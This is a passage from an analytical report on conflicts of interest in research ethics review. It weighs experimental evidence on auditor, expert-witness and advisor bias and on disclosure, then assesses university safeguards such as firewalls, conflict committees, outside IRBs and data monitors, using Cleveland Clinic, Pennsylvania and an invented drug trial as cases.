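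Factories in the treatment group also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that figure comes from a few extremely dirty control factories, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them. The regulator rarely closed or cut off power to a factory slightly over the limit, but did so or threatened to in more than 70 per cent of its actions against those at over ten times the limit.

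### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately, so only the package has proper experimental support. However, auditors in the treatment group reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed. Random assignment, central payment and repeat readings therefore had some effect together.

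The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus may have caused the jump, but it began for every factory in the group at once, so something else that changed then could also explain it. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after someone had recently repeated their readings, which suggests that checking helps on its own, though the researchers call that finding tentative.

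Random assignment and central payment are the parts people most often want to copy elsewhere, but nobody can tell from this experiment what either does alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that either would probably do little alone. If a central fund paid but factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. A proposal to have a neutral body assign ethics boards, with no checks on their work, can cite this paper's reasoning but not its results.

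The researchers also warned that two years is a short time and that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit, and under the old system these seem to have included the dirtiest factories. Better incentives for auditors can do little about factories that never hire one. The researchers roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they left out some of the factories' costs.

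### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

The Gujarat auditors probably knew that their figures were false, so their case is a good test of incentives but a poor test of self-serving bias. Expert witnesses are a better test of that bias. In American trials each side hires its own experts, though professional codes require them to be objective. Field studies find that experts lean towards the side that hired them, but lawyers also pick experts whose views they like. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that field data can't separate this selection from any effect of working for one side. A study of university boards would have the same problem, since the university picks the members.

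Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment in which neither side chose its experts. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers told some of the 108 participants that they were working for the prosecution, and others that they were working for the defence. Everyone scored the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment tools.

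Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On a 40-point checklist for psychopathic traits, the gap averaged about three points in each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. In nearly a third of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement between experts would have produced large gaps in both directions.

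The second tool left less to the expert's judgement, and the gap on it was smaller. This matters for ethics review because members must decide whether risks are "reasonable" without a scoring sheet. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether one side's experts were more biased than the other's.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between these groups, but participants told they were working for the defence gave more attention to evidence that weakened the child's statement.

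Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments on the same kind of judgement. Sauerland and colleagues produced a bias by sending participants a letter that argued the hiring side's position, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not produce one with similar letters. These results may differ from Murrie's because his experts believed they had a real client, while people in an online study know it is an exercise. The clarity of the evidence may matter too. In another experiment, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the side the experts were on seemed to matter more when the evidence was *not* blatantly flawed, although the summary's title suggests the opposite. The approval model would predict this finding, because a stake affects close decisions but not obvious ones.

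Attempts to train the bias away have been discouraging. Sauerland and colleagues asked participants in one experiment to consider evidence on both sides, and in another gave them alternative explanations to think through, but neither removed the bias. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants fill in a grid comparing every hypothesis with every piece of evidence, a method that intelligence analysts use, and it made no significant difference. Their sample was smaller than the 206 they had planned, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

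### What people believe in private

People may bias their public statements to say what their employer wants to hear. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether the bias also affects private opinions. Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five difficult accounting problems. Half were told that the company concerned had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them.

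Auditors who imagined the company as their client approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined the investor as their client. Their own valuations also leaned towards the client, but chance could explain that difference. The auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction over the Enron affair. An eight-point gap from a sentence about an imaginary client is therefore fairly impressive, although a real client would bring other pressures, including the fear of a lawsuit.

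The second experiment tested private belief directly. Groups of four people acted out the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave public advice. Then each gave the experimenter a confidential valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although all had read the same information and now had a reason to be accurate.

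The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The IRB members who told Campbell's team that industry ties did no harm may have misjudged their own bias in the same way.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some the chance of future business from their client. The type of pay had no significant effect on private valuations, but it did affect public advice. Agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's figure unchanged only 17 per cent of the time, against about half in the other groups, and most of the changes they suggested would have made the client's position more extreme. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of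 role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay on private valuations.

In a third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. The two sides still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a flat fee doesn't make a reviewer neutral, and distance from the client may help only a little.

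Moore and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the agents wanted their private answers to match the public positions they had already taken. This would still be a problem in practice, because a board member who has defended a study to colleagues, or approved its first stage, has the same reason to be consistent when the study comes up for renewal.

### Penalties or separation

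The Gujarat and laboratory results seem to support different conclusions. In Gujarat, changing the incentives removed most of the false reporting. Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties can correct professional judgement in the same way, because punishment is distant and uncertain while the client is familiar and close by. They conclude that ending the partisan relationship may be the only way to end the conflict of interest.

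Much of the disagreement disappears if the bias took two forms. An auditor who records a dust reading he never took knows what he is doing and will stop if he is likely to lose money by it, but that threat won't correct someone who sincerely misjudges what a company is worth, because he doesn't know he is biased. The model includes both kinds of reviewer, one who gives the institution extra weight and one who underestimates the risk. Nobody has measured how much of each bias there is in ethics review. Coast IRB, which approved GAO's fake device without checking the FDA's database, looks more like a case for checks and penalties. Pennsylvania's conflict committee is harder to classify, because its members saw the problem and still let Wilson keep his shares.

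The Gujarat result counts against the strongest version of the psychological argument, that ties to a client make honesty impossible. But it doesn't show that heavier penalties would eliminate the remaining false reports.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest, and it is meant to work by letting people correct for a bias they know about. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in an experiment published in 2005, which Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes in full. The participants were 147 students, split into estimators and advisors. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisors could examine the jars closely, and each suggested a value to an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

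Some advisors also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict, the estimators did not know about it, and in the other they read about it in a note in large type under the advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
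|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisors exaggerated more than twice as much when they knew that the estimator had been warned. Cain suggests that they may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect estimators to apply, or because they feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair, which Cain calls moral licensing. Estimators trusted the advice less after the warning, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration.

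The harm to the estimators is less certain than the change in the advisors. The estimators' errors grew significantly, but the fall in their pay just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The task was also awkward because most people undervalue coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but the estimators did badly because individual guesses were so scattered.

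Cain and his colleagues designed a second study to deal with this. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four real houses near the university, each keeping the same advisor for all four. Advisors who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisors with a conflict suggested an average of $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while those with no conflict suggested about $204,500.

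Sunita Sah later repeated the house study. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists her result as successful. Advisors again gave more biased advice after disclosing. But like the original, the repeat found little or no effect on recipients' accuracy, and recipients came out financially worse off with disclosure only when Sah pooled the two studies. The evidence that disclosure can make an advisor more biased is therefore fairly solid, at least in this setting, but the evidence that it leaves recipients worse off is weaker.

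Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found in experiments that disclosure could reduce advisors' bias as well as increase it. Disclosure reminds advisors of the norms of their role. Their advice can improve when the norm is to put the client first, but it gets worse when people expect everyone to look after themselves. Doctors and researchers would say that patients come first, so disclosure may work better in medicine than in a game with coins.

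Cain and Banker (2020) are less hopeful about disclosure. They argue that the experiments in which it works tend to make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Patients and board members rarely get such a clear signal, because most biased medical advice comes from people who believe it.

*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments, three of them using medical scenarios, in which disclosing a conflict of interest lowered people's trust in advice but could also make them more reluctant to reject it, since doing so might look like an accusation. Pennsylvania's consent form, which told participants that the university and Wilson had a financial interest in the trial, may have put some of them in this position.

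Review board members, unlike patients, are unlikely to worry much about offending an investigator they have never met. The nearest evidence on how reviewers use disclosures comes from scientific journals. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, reports a randomised trial in which some journal reviewers could see authors' conflict of interest disclosures and others could not. Seeing the disclosures did not change reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the work on seven other measures, even when authors had conflicts to report.

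Part of the reason may be that people struggle to set aside a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students learned which way whoever made the suggestion wanted to push them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An IRB usually starts from the investigator's own account of the risks. Telling members that the university owns the patent might make them suspicious of that account without giving them a better one.

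A board still needs to know about the licence so that it can ask for an independent safety monitor or send the study elsewhere. The experiments mostly tested disclosure as the only remedy, with the listener left to correct the advice without help. They provide much less evidence about disclosure that triggers some other action.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory concerns doctors who take money from drug companies. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, including antidepressants. The later federal law hardly changed the average payment to doctors, but companies paid larger sums to fewer of them. People sometimes avoid conflicts of interest when they know that others will see them. The coin experiment could not detect this effect because its advisors had no choice about having a conflict.

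### How far auditors and students stand in for ethics committees

The Gujarat auditors depended on their clients much as a commercial board does, since a factory that disliked a report could hire another auditor the next year. The forensic and accounting experiments are closer to the situation of a university board, because assigning people to a side biased them even though their pay did not depend on their answer.

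An IRB member's official role, however, is to protect the participants. If a sentence on a form can bias an accountant towards an imaginary client, then years of instruction to put participants first might bias a board member towards participants. But the member also has a reason to favor the institution, which employs them. The experiments assigned people to only one side at a time, so they don't show which influence would be stronger. Klitzman's interviews included examples of members favoring each side.

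Most of the experiments tested people deciding alone, whereas an ethics board discusses a study and votes. Discussion could correct individual errors, especially if an outsider or a non-scientist speaks up. It would do less to correct a bias that most members share because they have the same employer.

The size of the effects is the result least likely to transfer to ethics boards. Students playing for a few dollars had no professional reputation to lose and no patients to consider, and the researchers deliberately gave the auditors problems without clear answers. Ethics boards also review many routine studies, where there may be no close decision that bias could change. But their hardest judgements, about whether a risk is reasonable, leave more room for interpretation than either of Murrie's scoring tools.

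The Gujarat reform is hard to copy in full because ethics review lacks a right answer. A second board could review a random sample of the first board's studies without seeing its verdicts, which would be the nearest equivalent of a repeat reading. But two careful boards can honestly disagree about an acceptable risk, so a mismatch would be much weaker evidence of bias than a false dust reading. Paying boards a bonus for agreeing could also lead them to guess each other's answers. The mock study plans on GAO's list would avoid some of these problems, because the checkers would know in advance what a good board ought to catch.

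## Which safeguards kept university review independent

Nobody seems to have tested universities' safeguards by changing the rules for some institutions and not others, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat. The evidence consists of recommendations, written policies and a few documented cases of what a safeguard did.

The table grades this evidence. Direct evidence shows what happened to research in which the reviewing institution had a financial stake. Indirect evidence comes from a related setting, such as auditing, researchers' personal conflicts, or boards with no known stake in a study. "Recommendation only" means experts proposed the safeguard, and universities may have adopted it, but nobody has reported its effect on review.

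| Safeguard | Which of the four tests it serves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between money and research | Reviewers refuse when they should | Indirect |
| Standing committee on institutional conflicts | Reviewers see the facts | Direct, from two cases with opposite results |
| Rebuttable presumption against testing one's own product | Reviewers refuse when they should | Recommendation only |
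| Outside IRB | Reviewers refuse when they should, and the refusal holds | Indirect |
| Running the decisive trial elsewhere | Reviewers refuse when they should | Recommendation only |
| Independent data monitoring | Reviewers see the facts once the trial is under way | Indirect |
| Selling or freezing the stake | Reviewers refuse when they should | Indirect |
| Disclosure to participants | None directly | Indirect, mostly discouraging |
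| Reporting to the governing board | The refusal holds | Recommendation only |
| Accreditation | Reviewers can refuse, because procedures are sound | Indirect, discouraging |
| Regulator able to suspend research | Reviewers can refuse, and somebody outside can stop a study if they don't | Direct from one case, indirect from two |

### The 2008 recommendations and an invented trial

Many of these measures appear in a 2008 report by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and the Association of American Universities. According to the Institute of Medicine, the two groups wrote it partly because medical centres had not carried out the AAMC's 2002 recommendations. They asked universities to separate financial decisions from research decisions, and not to conduct human research in which they had a stake unless there was a compelling case for an exception. A standing committee would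 apply the rules to both the institution and its officials. It could have the university sell its shares, take a conflicted official out of the decision, turn the study down, ask another institution's IRB to review it, or tell participants about the stake.

An invented trial helps show what each safeguard would do. A university has patented a heart failure drug and licensed it to a private company in return for 5 per cent of the shares and a 3 per cent royalty on sales. Investors value the company at $40 million, so the university's shares are worth $2 million. The professor who invented the drug will lead its first trial in people, with 30 patients at the university's own hospital. If the trial goes well, the company might be worth $200 million and the university's shares $10 million. Animal studies suggest that high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the IRB has to decide whether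 the planned doses are too high.

### Separating the money from the review

A firewall would keep the university's licensing staff off the IRB and out of decisions about the IRB's budget. Most medical schools in the 2006 survey of deans had some separation on paper, but only 61 per cent separated research from technology transfer, while 94 per cent separated it from investment management.

Duke University's medical centre had a weaker arrangement in the 1990s. Its Office of Grants and Contracts administered the IRB, according to Duke Health, and the office's director and assistant director sat on the board. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reported that federal inspectors called this a conflict of interest. An office that brings in research contracts has a reason to want studies approved. The inspectors did not show that these two members had changed any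 decision.

A firewall has two weaknesses. It separates people at the same level, but the head of technology transfer and the head of research usually answer to the same president. In the invented trial, nobody from the licensing office could phone the IRB's chair, but a dean who knew about the shares could still make clear that the trial mattered. A firewall can also keep the reviewers ignorant. The Hutchinson committee knew nothing about the centre's shares, and this did not protect the patients in Protocol 126. Someone on the financial side therefore has to tell the conflict office about the licence, and McCoy's interviews showed that this often happens late.

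Some policies exempt investments that a firewall already separates from research. Washington University in St. Louis (2009, last revised 2024) does not require review of shares managed by its investment company. This makes sense if the company's managers and the researchers know nothing of each other's work. The exemption would not cover the 5 per cent stake in the invented trial, because the university got those shares through a licence.

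AHLA's *Objectivity v. Commercialization* (2011), a paper from a meeting of health lawyers, recommends separating financial interests from research decisions and suggests that separation within one department may sometimes be enough. Nobody has compared review boards' decisions with and without such separation. The closest experiment is discouraging. In Moore's study, agents who never met their clients were only slightly less biased than those who did, and the difference could be due to chance.

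### A committee for the institution's own conflicts

A standing committee makes someone responsible for identifying the university's stake and deciding what to do about it. Washington University's committee usually has at least six members, and at least one should have no affiliation with the university. An unaffiliated member should be present for a quorum, though federal rules do not require this of IRBs. Members must step aside if they have a personal stake, work on the study, or report directly to an official whose interests are under review.

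The chancellor, however, appoints the members and has final authority over how the university manages its conflicts. Appeals go to a committee that the chancellor sets up. In the invented trial, the committee could insist on a lower first dose or an outside monitor, but the chancellor, who is also responsible for the university's finances, could overrule it. A university can fairly easily make a review committee independent of the research team, but making it independent of the university itself is harder.

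A committee can also miss a stake because its rules are too narrow. The Institute of Medicine reported that, among schools with institutional policies in 2006, 80 per cent covered royalties and 73 per cent covered milestone payments. A policy that covered only shares would include the 5 per cent shareholding but miss the royalty, which could easily be worth more. If the drug's annual sales reached $300 million, the university would receive $9 million a year in royalties.

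Workload may lead a full committee to decide fewer cases itself over time. *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice* (Derwin, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, a large non-profit hospital in Ohio, handled doctors' financial ties to the makers of products they used on patients. The full committee decided 32 of the first 78 cases but only 7 of the next 79, and a smaller group decided the rest. The committee may have settled the hard questions early, but a university that sends most cases to a small group should still check that its outside members see the important ones.

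The direct evidence on such committees comes from Pennsylvania and Cleveland. Pennsylvania's committee knew about the stakes in Genovo in 1995 and let Wilson keep his shares but limited his control. Cleveland's committee had more effect, at least at first.

### The Cleveland Clinic after AtriCure

The Cleveland Clinic set up a venture capital fund, Foundation Medical Partners, and invested $25 million in return for 38 per cent of the profits. Health Care Renewal's *Was Topol Fired for Investigating Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic?* (2005) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of what followed. Delos Cosgrove, a heart surgeon who later became the Clinic's chief executive, was one of the fund's three managing partners. In 2002 the fund invested $3 million in AtriCure, whose device treats an irregular heart rhythm by destroying small areas of heart tissue. Cosgrove joined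 AtriCure's board and stood to earn royalties on another device he had developed for it. The fund also invested in two other companies with trials at the Clinic.

The Clinic's conflict-of-interest committee learned of these investments in the winter of 2004–05. In February the IRB told researchers testing the three companies' products to put a "voluntary" hold on their work. It lifted the hold in May, after the Clinic reworded the consent forms. When the committee began looking into Cosgrove's roles, he left AtriCure's board and said he would give up his position at the fund.

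This may be the clearest published case of an in-house board stopping research because its own institution had a stake. When the board learned of the stake, it put the research on hold for about three months, even though the stake involved the chief executive. The success was limited because the fund had owned its AtriCure shares for more than two years before the committee found out, and the only remedy was better disclosure.

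The investigation of Cosgrove, the chief executive, lost one of its investigators through his own decision. In December 2005 he told Eric Topol, a prominent cardiologist and member of the conflicts committee, that Topol was losing his top post at the Clinic's medical school, which also removed him from the committee. Cosgrove called it a streamlining move. Roy Poses, who wrote the blog, thought it more credible that the Clinic was punishing a whistleblower, but Topol had also publicly criticised Merck over the painkiller Vioxx, and Poses later called the case murky.

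It is also unclear whether the Clinic later pulled out of AtriCure's research because of the conflict. AtriCure's chief executive said in early 2006 that the Clinic had withdrawn from a trial and suspended a training programme. But Kensik (2006) reported that the surgeon involved said he had withdrawn because the trial had too few patients, and that the Clinic had not cancelled the programme.

In May 2006 the Cleveland Clinic's trustees took investment decisions away from doctors and administrators. They also created a permanent trustee committee to receive regular reports on conflicts of interest, which committees of doctors had mostly handled before, according to KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic Board Revises Conflict-of-Interest Policies*. The IRB would get more information about researchers' interests and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cleveland Clinic to change conflict-of-interest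 policies*, complete information about the Clinic's own investments.

The Clinic enforced its rules against at least one senior doctor soon afterwards. That August it removed Jay Yadav, a cardiologist, for failing to disclose his interest in a stroke-prevention device, FDAnews' *Cleveland Clinic Releases Heart Doctor for Conflict of Interest* reported. Yadav disputed this in a lawsuit, according to Katsnelson's *Doc fired for industry ties sues hospital*. Enforcing a rule against an employee is much easier than enforcing it against the employer, so the case is weak evidence of how the Clinic would treat its own holdings.

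### Reporting to the governing board

Trustees can protect a conflicts committee because they can overrule the president. Cleveland's reform is the best-documented attempt to give them this job, and the Institute of Medicine later recommended that trustees take it on. David Rothman, a historian who had doubted that institutions could discipline their own finances, called the trustees' involvement encouraging.

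Trustees can have the same conflict, though. They are responsible for the institution's finances, and the chair of the Cleveland Clinic's committee acknowledged that some might have minor dealings with the Clinic. The trustees also kept the new database of conflicts private. In Ideastream Public Media's *New Clinic Conflict of Interest Policy* (2006), Adil Shamoo, a biochemist who edited a journal on research accountability, objected that the Clinic was asking the public to rely on its goodwill. Nobody has published figures on whether the Clinic's IRB refused or changed more studies after 2006.

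Washington University's committee reports to the chancellor and the chair of the trustees' audit committee once a year. In the hypothetical trial, all 30 patients might have received the drug before a trustee read about it. An immediate report whenever management overrules the committee would be more useful than an annual summary, because that is when the committee needs help.

### Whether an owner may test its own product

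In *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* (2005), Ross McKinney of Duke University and David Korn of the AAMC debated whether a university should run trials of a drug in which it holds commercial rights. McKinney would allow it if an outside board approved the trial, while Korn would normally forbid it.

McKinney compared the university with a drug company. Both want their product to succeed and both answer to the FDA, and nobody bans companies from sponsoring trials of their own drugs. The main difference for patients' safety, he argued, is that a company takes its plans to an independent IRB while a university uses its own. A university with a stake should therefore use an outside board with real authority. It should also have an independent committee monitor the data, audit the trial thoroughly, and ensure that all meaningful results are published, including negative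 ones.

He thought a broader ban would do patients more harm than good, because inventors care more than anyone else about getting a treatment into use and moving their trials to other institutions would slow development. If oversight was already good, the ban would add little safety.

Korn argued that universities receive generous public money and light federal supervision because people trust them to be impartial, and that a university that tests its own products puts that trust at risk. He defended the AAMC's rebuttable presumption, under which an institution with a stake in the research should not do it without compelling circumstances, such as a capability that no other institution has. The AAMC's task force had intensely debated an outright ban but rejected it because it might keep useful discoveries from patients.

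Korn's main objections to McKinney's plan were that it would be unworkable, because outsiders would have to involve themselves too deeply in the university's research, and that the public would not see the safeguards anyway. He also thought the safeguards seemed designed mainly to protect institutions' financial interests.

The objection about workability looks weaker now, since independent boards review about half of American drug research. Korn's point about public trust is harder to answer, because a trial can be safe and still look self-serving. But his proposal lets the institution decide whether its circumstances are compelling. He asked for "disinterested scrutiny" of each case without explaining who inside a conflicted institution could provide it.

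McKinney's plan had a similar, serious weakness. It relied on outside boards, but he conceded that commercial boards depend on pleasing their customers. In his first statement he would have required an outside board whenever an institutional conflict arose, but in his reply to Korn he said only that one would be preferable in most cases. Neither he nor Korn had data on how many harmful trials their rules would prevent or how many useful ones they would delay.

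Much of the disagreement is about what the safeguard is for. If the aim is to protect the 30 heart patients, McKinney's package covers more of the ways they could be harmed, because somebody would watch the trial after approval. If the aim is to keep the public's trust, or to avoid relying on a long list of safeguards that all have to work, Korn's default against the trial is better. A university could also combine the two by keeping Korn's default and requiring all of McKinney's measures whenever it made an exception.

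### How a presumption gets rebutted

The AAMC deliberately left "compelling" undefined, and universities have defined it differently. Under the University of Rochester's criteria, which the Institute of Medicine quotes, the case for taking part is stronger if other institutions are also running the study, and if the university plays a fairly passive role and enrols few people. It is also stronger if participants would be at more risk without the university's involvement, or if the university's researchers or facilities are essential and hard to find elsewhere.

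Washington University's list of possible compelling circumstances includes unique expertise among its investigators and access to a treatment that patients could not otherwise get. Almost any first trial of a drug the university invented would meet both, including the hypothetical trial, because the inventor knows the most about the drug and nobody else offers it. The hypothetical trial would do worse under Rochester's criteria because it has a single site and the university would run everything, although its small size of 30 patients would count in its favor.

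A presumption that can be set aside because of the inventor's expertise could be easiest to set aside in the riskiest trials, where that expertise matters most. Washington University partly corrects for this by asking for stronger justification as the risk rises, and its committee considers the phase of the trial. A stricter test would be whether another hospital could do the trial safely with the inventor's advice.

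Cleveland Clinic's current *Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2012, last reviewed in 2021) has a heading that announces a presumption against research in which the Clinic has a financial interest. But the text below it requires only that the conflict-of-interest programme approve the study, and adds that a management plan "may be required". The policy sets clear triggers, including any shares in a private sponsor and more than $100,000 in a public one, but does not require anyone to show compelling circumstances.

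Counting how many studies each committee turned down, allowed with conditions, or allowed unchanged would be a useful check. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether a presumption stops many doubtful trials or none. COGR's *Analyzing Personal Financial and Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Academic Research Contexts* (2023), a guide from an association of research universities, notes that institutions' approaches vary with their culture and tolerance for risk, so the counts might differ considerably.

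### Moving the trial or the review

The University of North Carolina has one of the more specific lists of reasons for review. According to UNC Lineberger, its cancer centre, a trial may need review if the university owns the patent, holds shares in the sponsor, has licensed the patent to the sponsor, or manufactures the product on campus. The risk is greater if the inventors work at the university, the trial is the first phase of human testing, or several of these reasons apply at once. The invented trial meets three of the four conditions for review and all three that raise the risk.

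The committee can then require an outside IRB or add outside reviewers to the university's own board. It can also bar the inventor from the trial, stop the university from sponsoring it, or forbid the university to run the first phase. None of these steps is automatic. The centre's own example of a first-phase trial at the university tests an engineered cell therapy that the university owns, so the university can evidently run some first-phase trials of its own inventions.

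Running the trial at another hospital keeps the university's loyalties out of everyday decisions, such as whether a patient is well enough for the next dose. This helps less if the inventor still designs the study and the licensee pays for it, or if the new hospital also holds shares. A good compromise might be to keep small early studies at the university and run the decisive trial elsewhere.

The University of Pennsylvania did roughly this with a later invention, a cancer treatment made from patients' own re-engineered T-cells, which it licensed to Novartis in 2012. Doctors at the university and the neighbouring children's hospital ran the first trials, while the university managed the conflicts of interest. Novartis then sponsored the main trial at about two dozen hospitals in several countries, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2017. At least in this case, spreading the decisive trial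 among many hospitals did not keep a university's invention from reaching patients, as McKinney had worried it would. But the treatment's effectiveness is weak evidence that the university's reviewers were independent, because a lax board might have approved its trials too.

An outside IRB is easier to arrange than an outside trial, and its reviewers have no loyalty to the university, but they still depend on whoever chooses and pays them. In the invented trial, the university could send the study to a commercial board that the licensee already uses, and if that board refused, the licensee could try another. A university that merely picks its own outside board has adopted no part of the Gujarat reform. Minnesota's private board recommended ending one of the 12 psychiatry studies it received, which suggests that a second review can find problems, though the university had no known ownership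 stake in those studies.

### Watching the trial after approval

Ethics approval covers only a study's plan, and some of the worst failures at Pennsylvania happened after approval. An independent data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who examine results as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. UNC Lineberger's list includes such a committee, an outside statistician and an outside medical monitor. The university can also require outsiders to review the data before publication. Cleveland introduced a similar review of data from some studies by statisticians or outside specialists, according to KFF Health News' *Cleveland Clinic's Topol Severs Ties to Health, Drug Companies*.

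The North Carolina centre can also ban "single subject exceptions", which let researchers enrol someone who does not meet the trial's entry criteria. An outside monitor who checked eligibility before each dose would probably have stopped Gelsinger's infusion, and one who received the earlier patients' liver results could have insisted on a pause.

In the invented trial, a monitor would check every patient's heart tracing before the next group received a higher dose. The professor and the monitor might disagree about a small irregularity, but the monitor would have no shares and no attachment to the drug. This check is probably the most valuable addition to the trial because it provides new information while a decision can still prevent harm.

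Monitors depend on the data they receive, however. The FDA accused Wilson of giving the university's IRB inaccurate safety reports, and a monitoring committee that relied on the same reports would have been no better informed. Gujarat's inspectors avoided relying on others' reports by taking their own readings. Monitors could similarly get results directly from the laboratory, and have the power to pause dosing themselves instead of advising the university to do so.

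### Selling the stake or telling people about it

In the approval model, selling the shares reduces the institution's gain from the study and brings a loyal reviewer's cut-off back towards a neutral one. Under Washington University's policy, if the committee decides that it can't manage a conflict, the university must eliminate the stake or reduce it below the threshold. Otherwise, "the Research cannot move forward".

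Selling its shares would cost the university in the invented trial a possible $8 million gain, so there is good reason to expect resistance. The university would also keep its royalty unless it sold that as well. Even with no money at stake, reviewers might favour a colleague's discovery. In Moore's experiments, agents were biased towards their clients even when paid a flat fee.

Freezing the stake is a much weaker safeguard. If the university promises not to sell until the trial ends, officials can't profit from early results by timing a sale, but the university still gains if the drug succeeds. Making shares nonvoting, as Pennsylvania's committee recommended for Wilson's shares, has the same weakness. A freeze is best used to prevent insider dealing while other measures protect the review.

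Disclosure to participants does not change what the university stands to gain. The health lawyers at the 2011 meeting thought disclosure was necessary but might be only the minimum. Cleveland's IRB lifted its hold once the consent forms had changed, so the Clinic treated disclosure as most of what was needed.

Derwin and colleagues summarise better evidence, a randomised experiment at the same hospital. Patients who received a letter about their doctor's financial ties knew more about them, but trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as before. Patients wanted the information, which is a good reason to provide it, and those unsure whether their doctor had a conflict trusted the doctor less. But if disclosure doesn't change patients' trust, a hospital can't count on their refusing to enrol as a substitute for review.

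In the invented trial, a sentence about the 5 per cent would let a patient ask questions but would not help them judge whether the starting dose was too high. Someone with the animal data and the power to change the dose has to make that judgment.

### Accreditation

Accreditation lets an outside body inspect a whole research programme, including its written procedures, training and records. Inspectors can find a board that has no rule on conflicts of interest or keeps poor minutes. Accreditation is less suited to finding a board that follows its procedures and still approves too much, because inspectors would have to judge the board's decisions as well as its paperwork.

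The University of Minnesota was accredited when outside reviewers found that its ethics board was short of time and expertise. An accredited university can have a weak board, so accreditation should not count as evidence that a particular review was independent. One case can't show that accreditation is useless, and the process may have improved other boards.

In the invented trial, an accreditor might check that the university had a conflicts committee that kept minutes, but it would probably not examine the dose.

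### Regulators that can stop research

The strongest outside safeguard is a regulator that can halt an institution's research. In 1999 universities promised to follow federal rules on human research through agreements called assurances, which the government could suspend. The Office for Protection from Research Risks inspected Duke's medical centre in December 1998. It found meetings without a quorum, poor records and inadequate review of continuing studies, as well as the two grants officials on the board. Duke also had only one IRB, which was too few for its volume of research.

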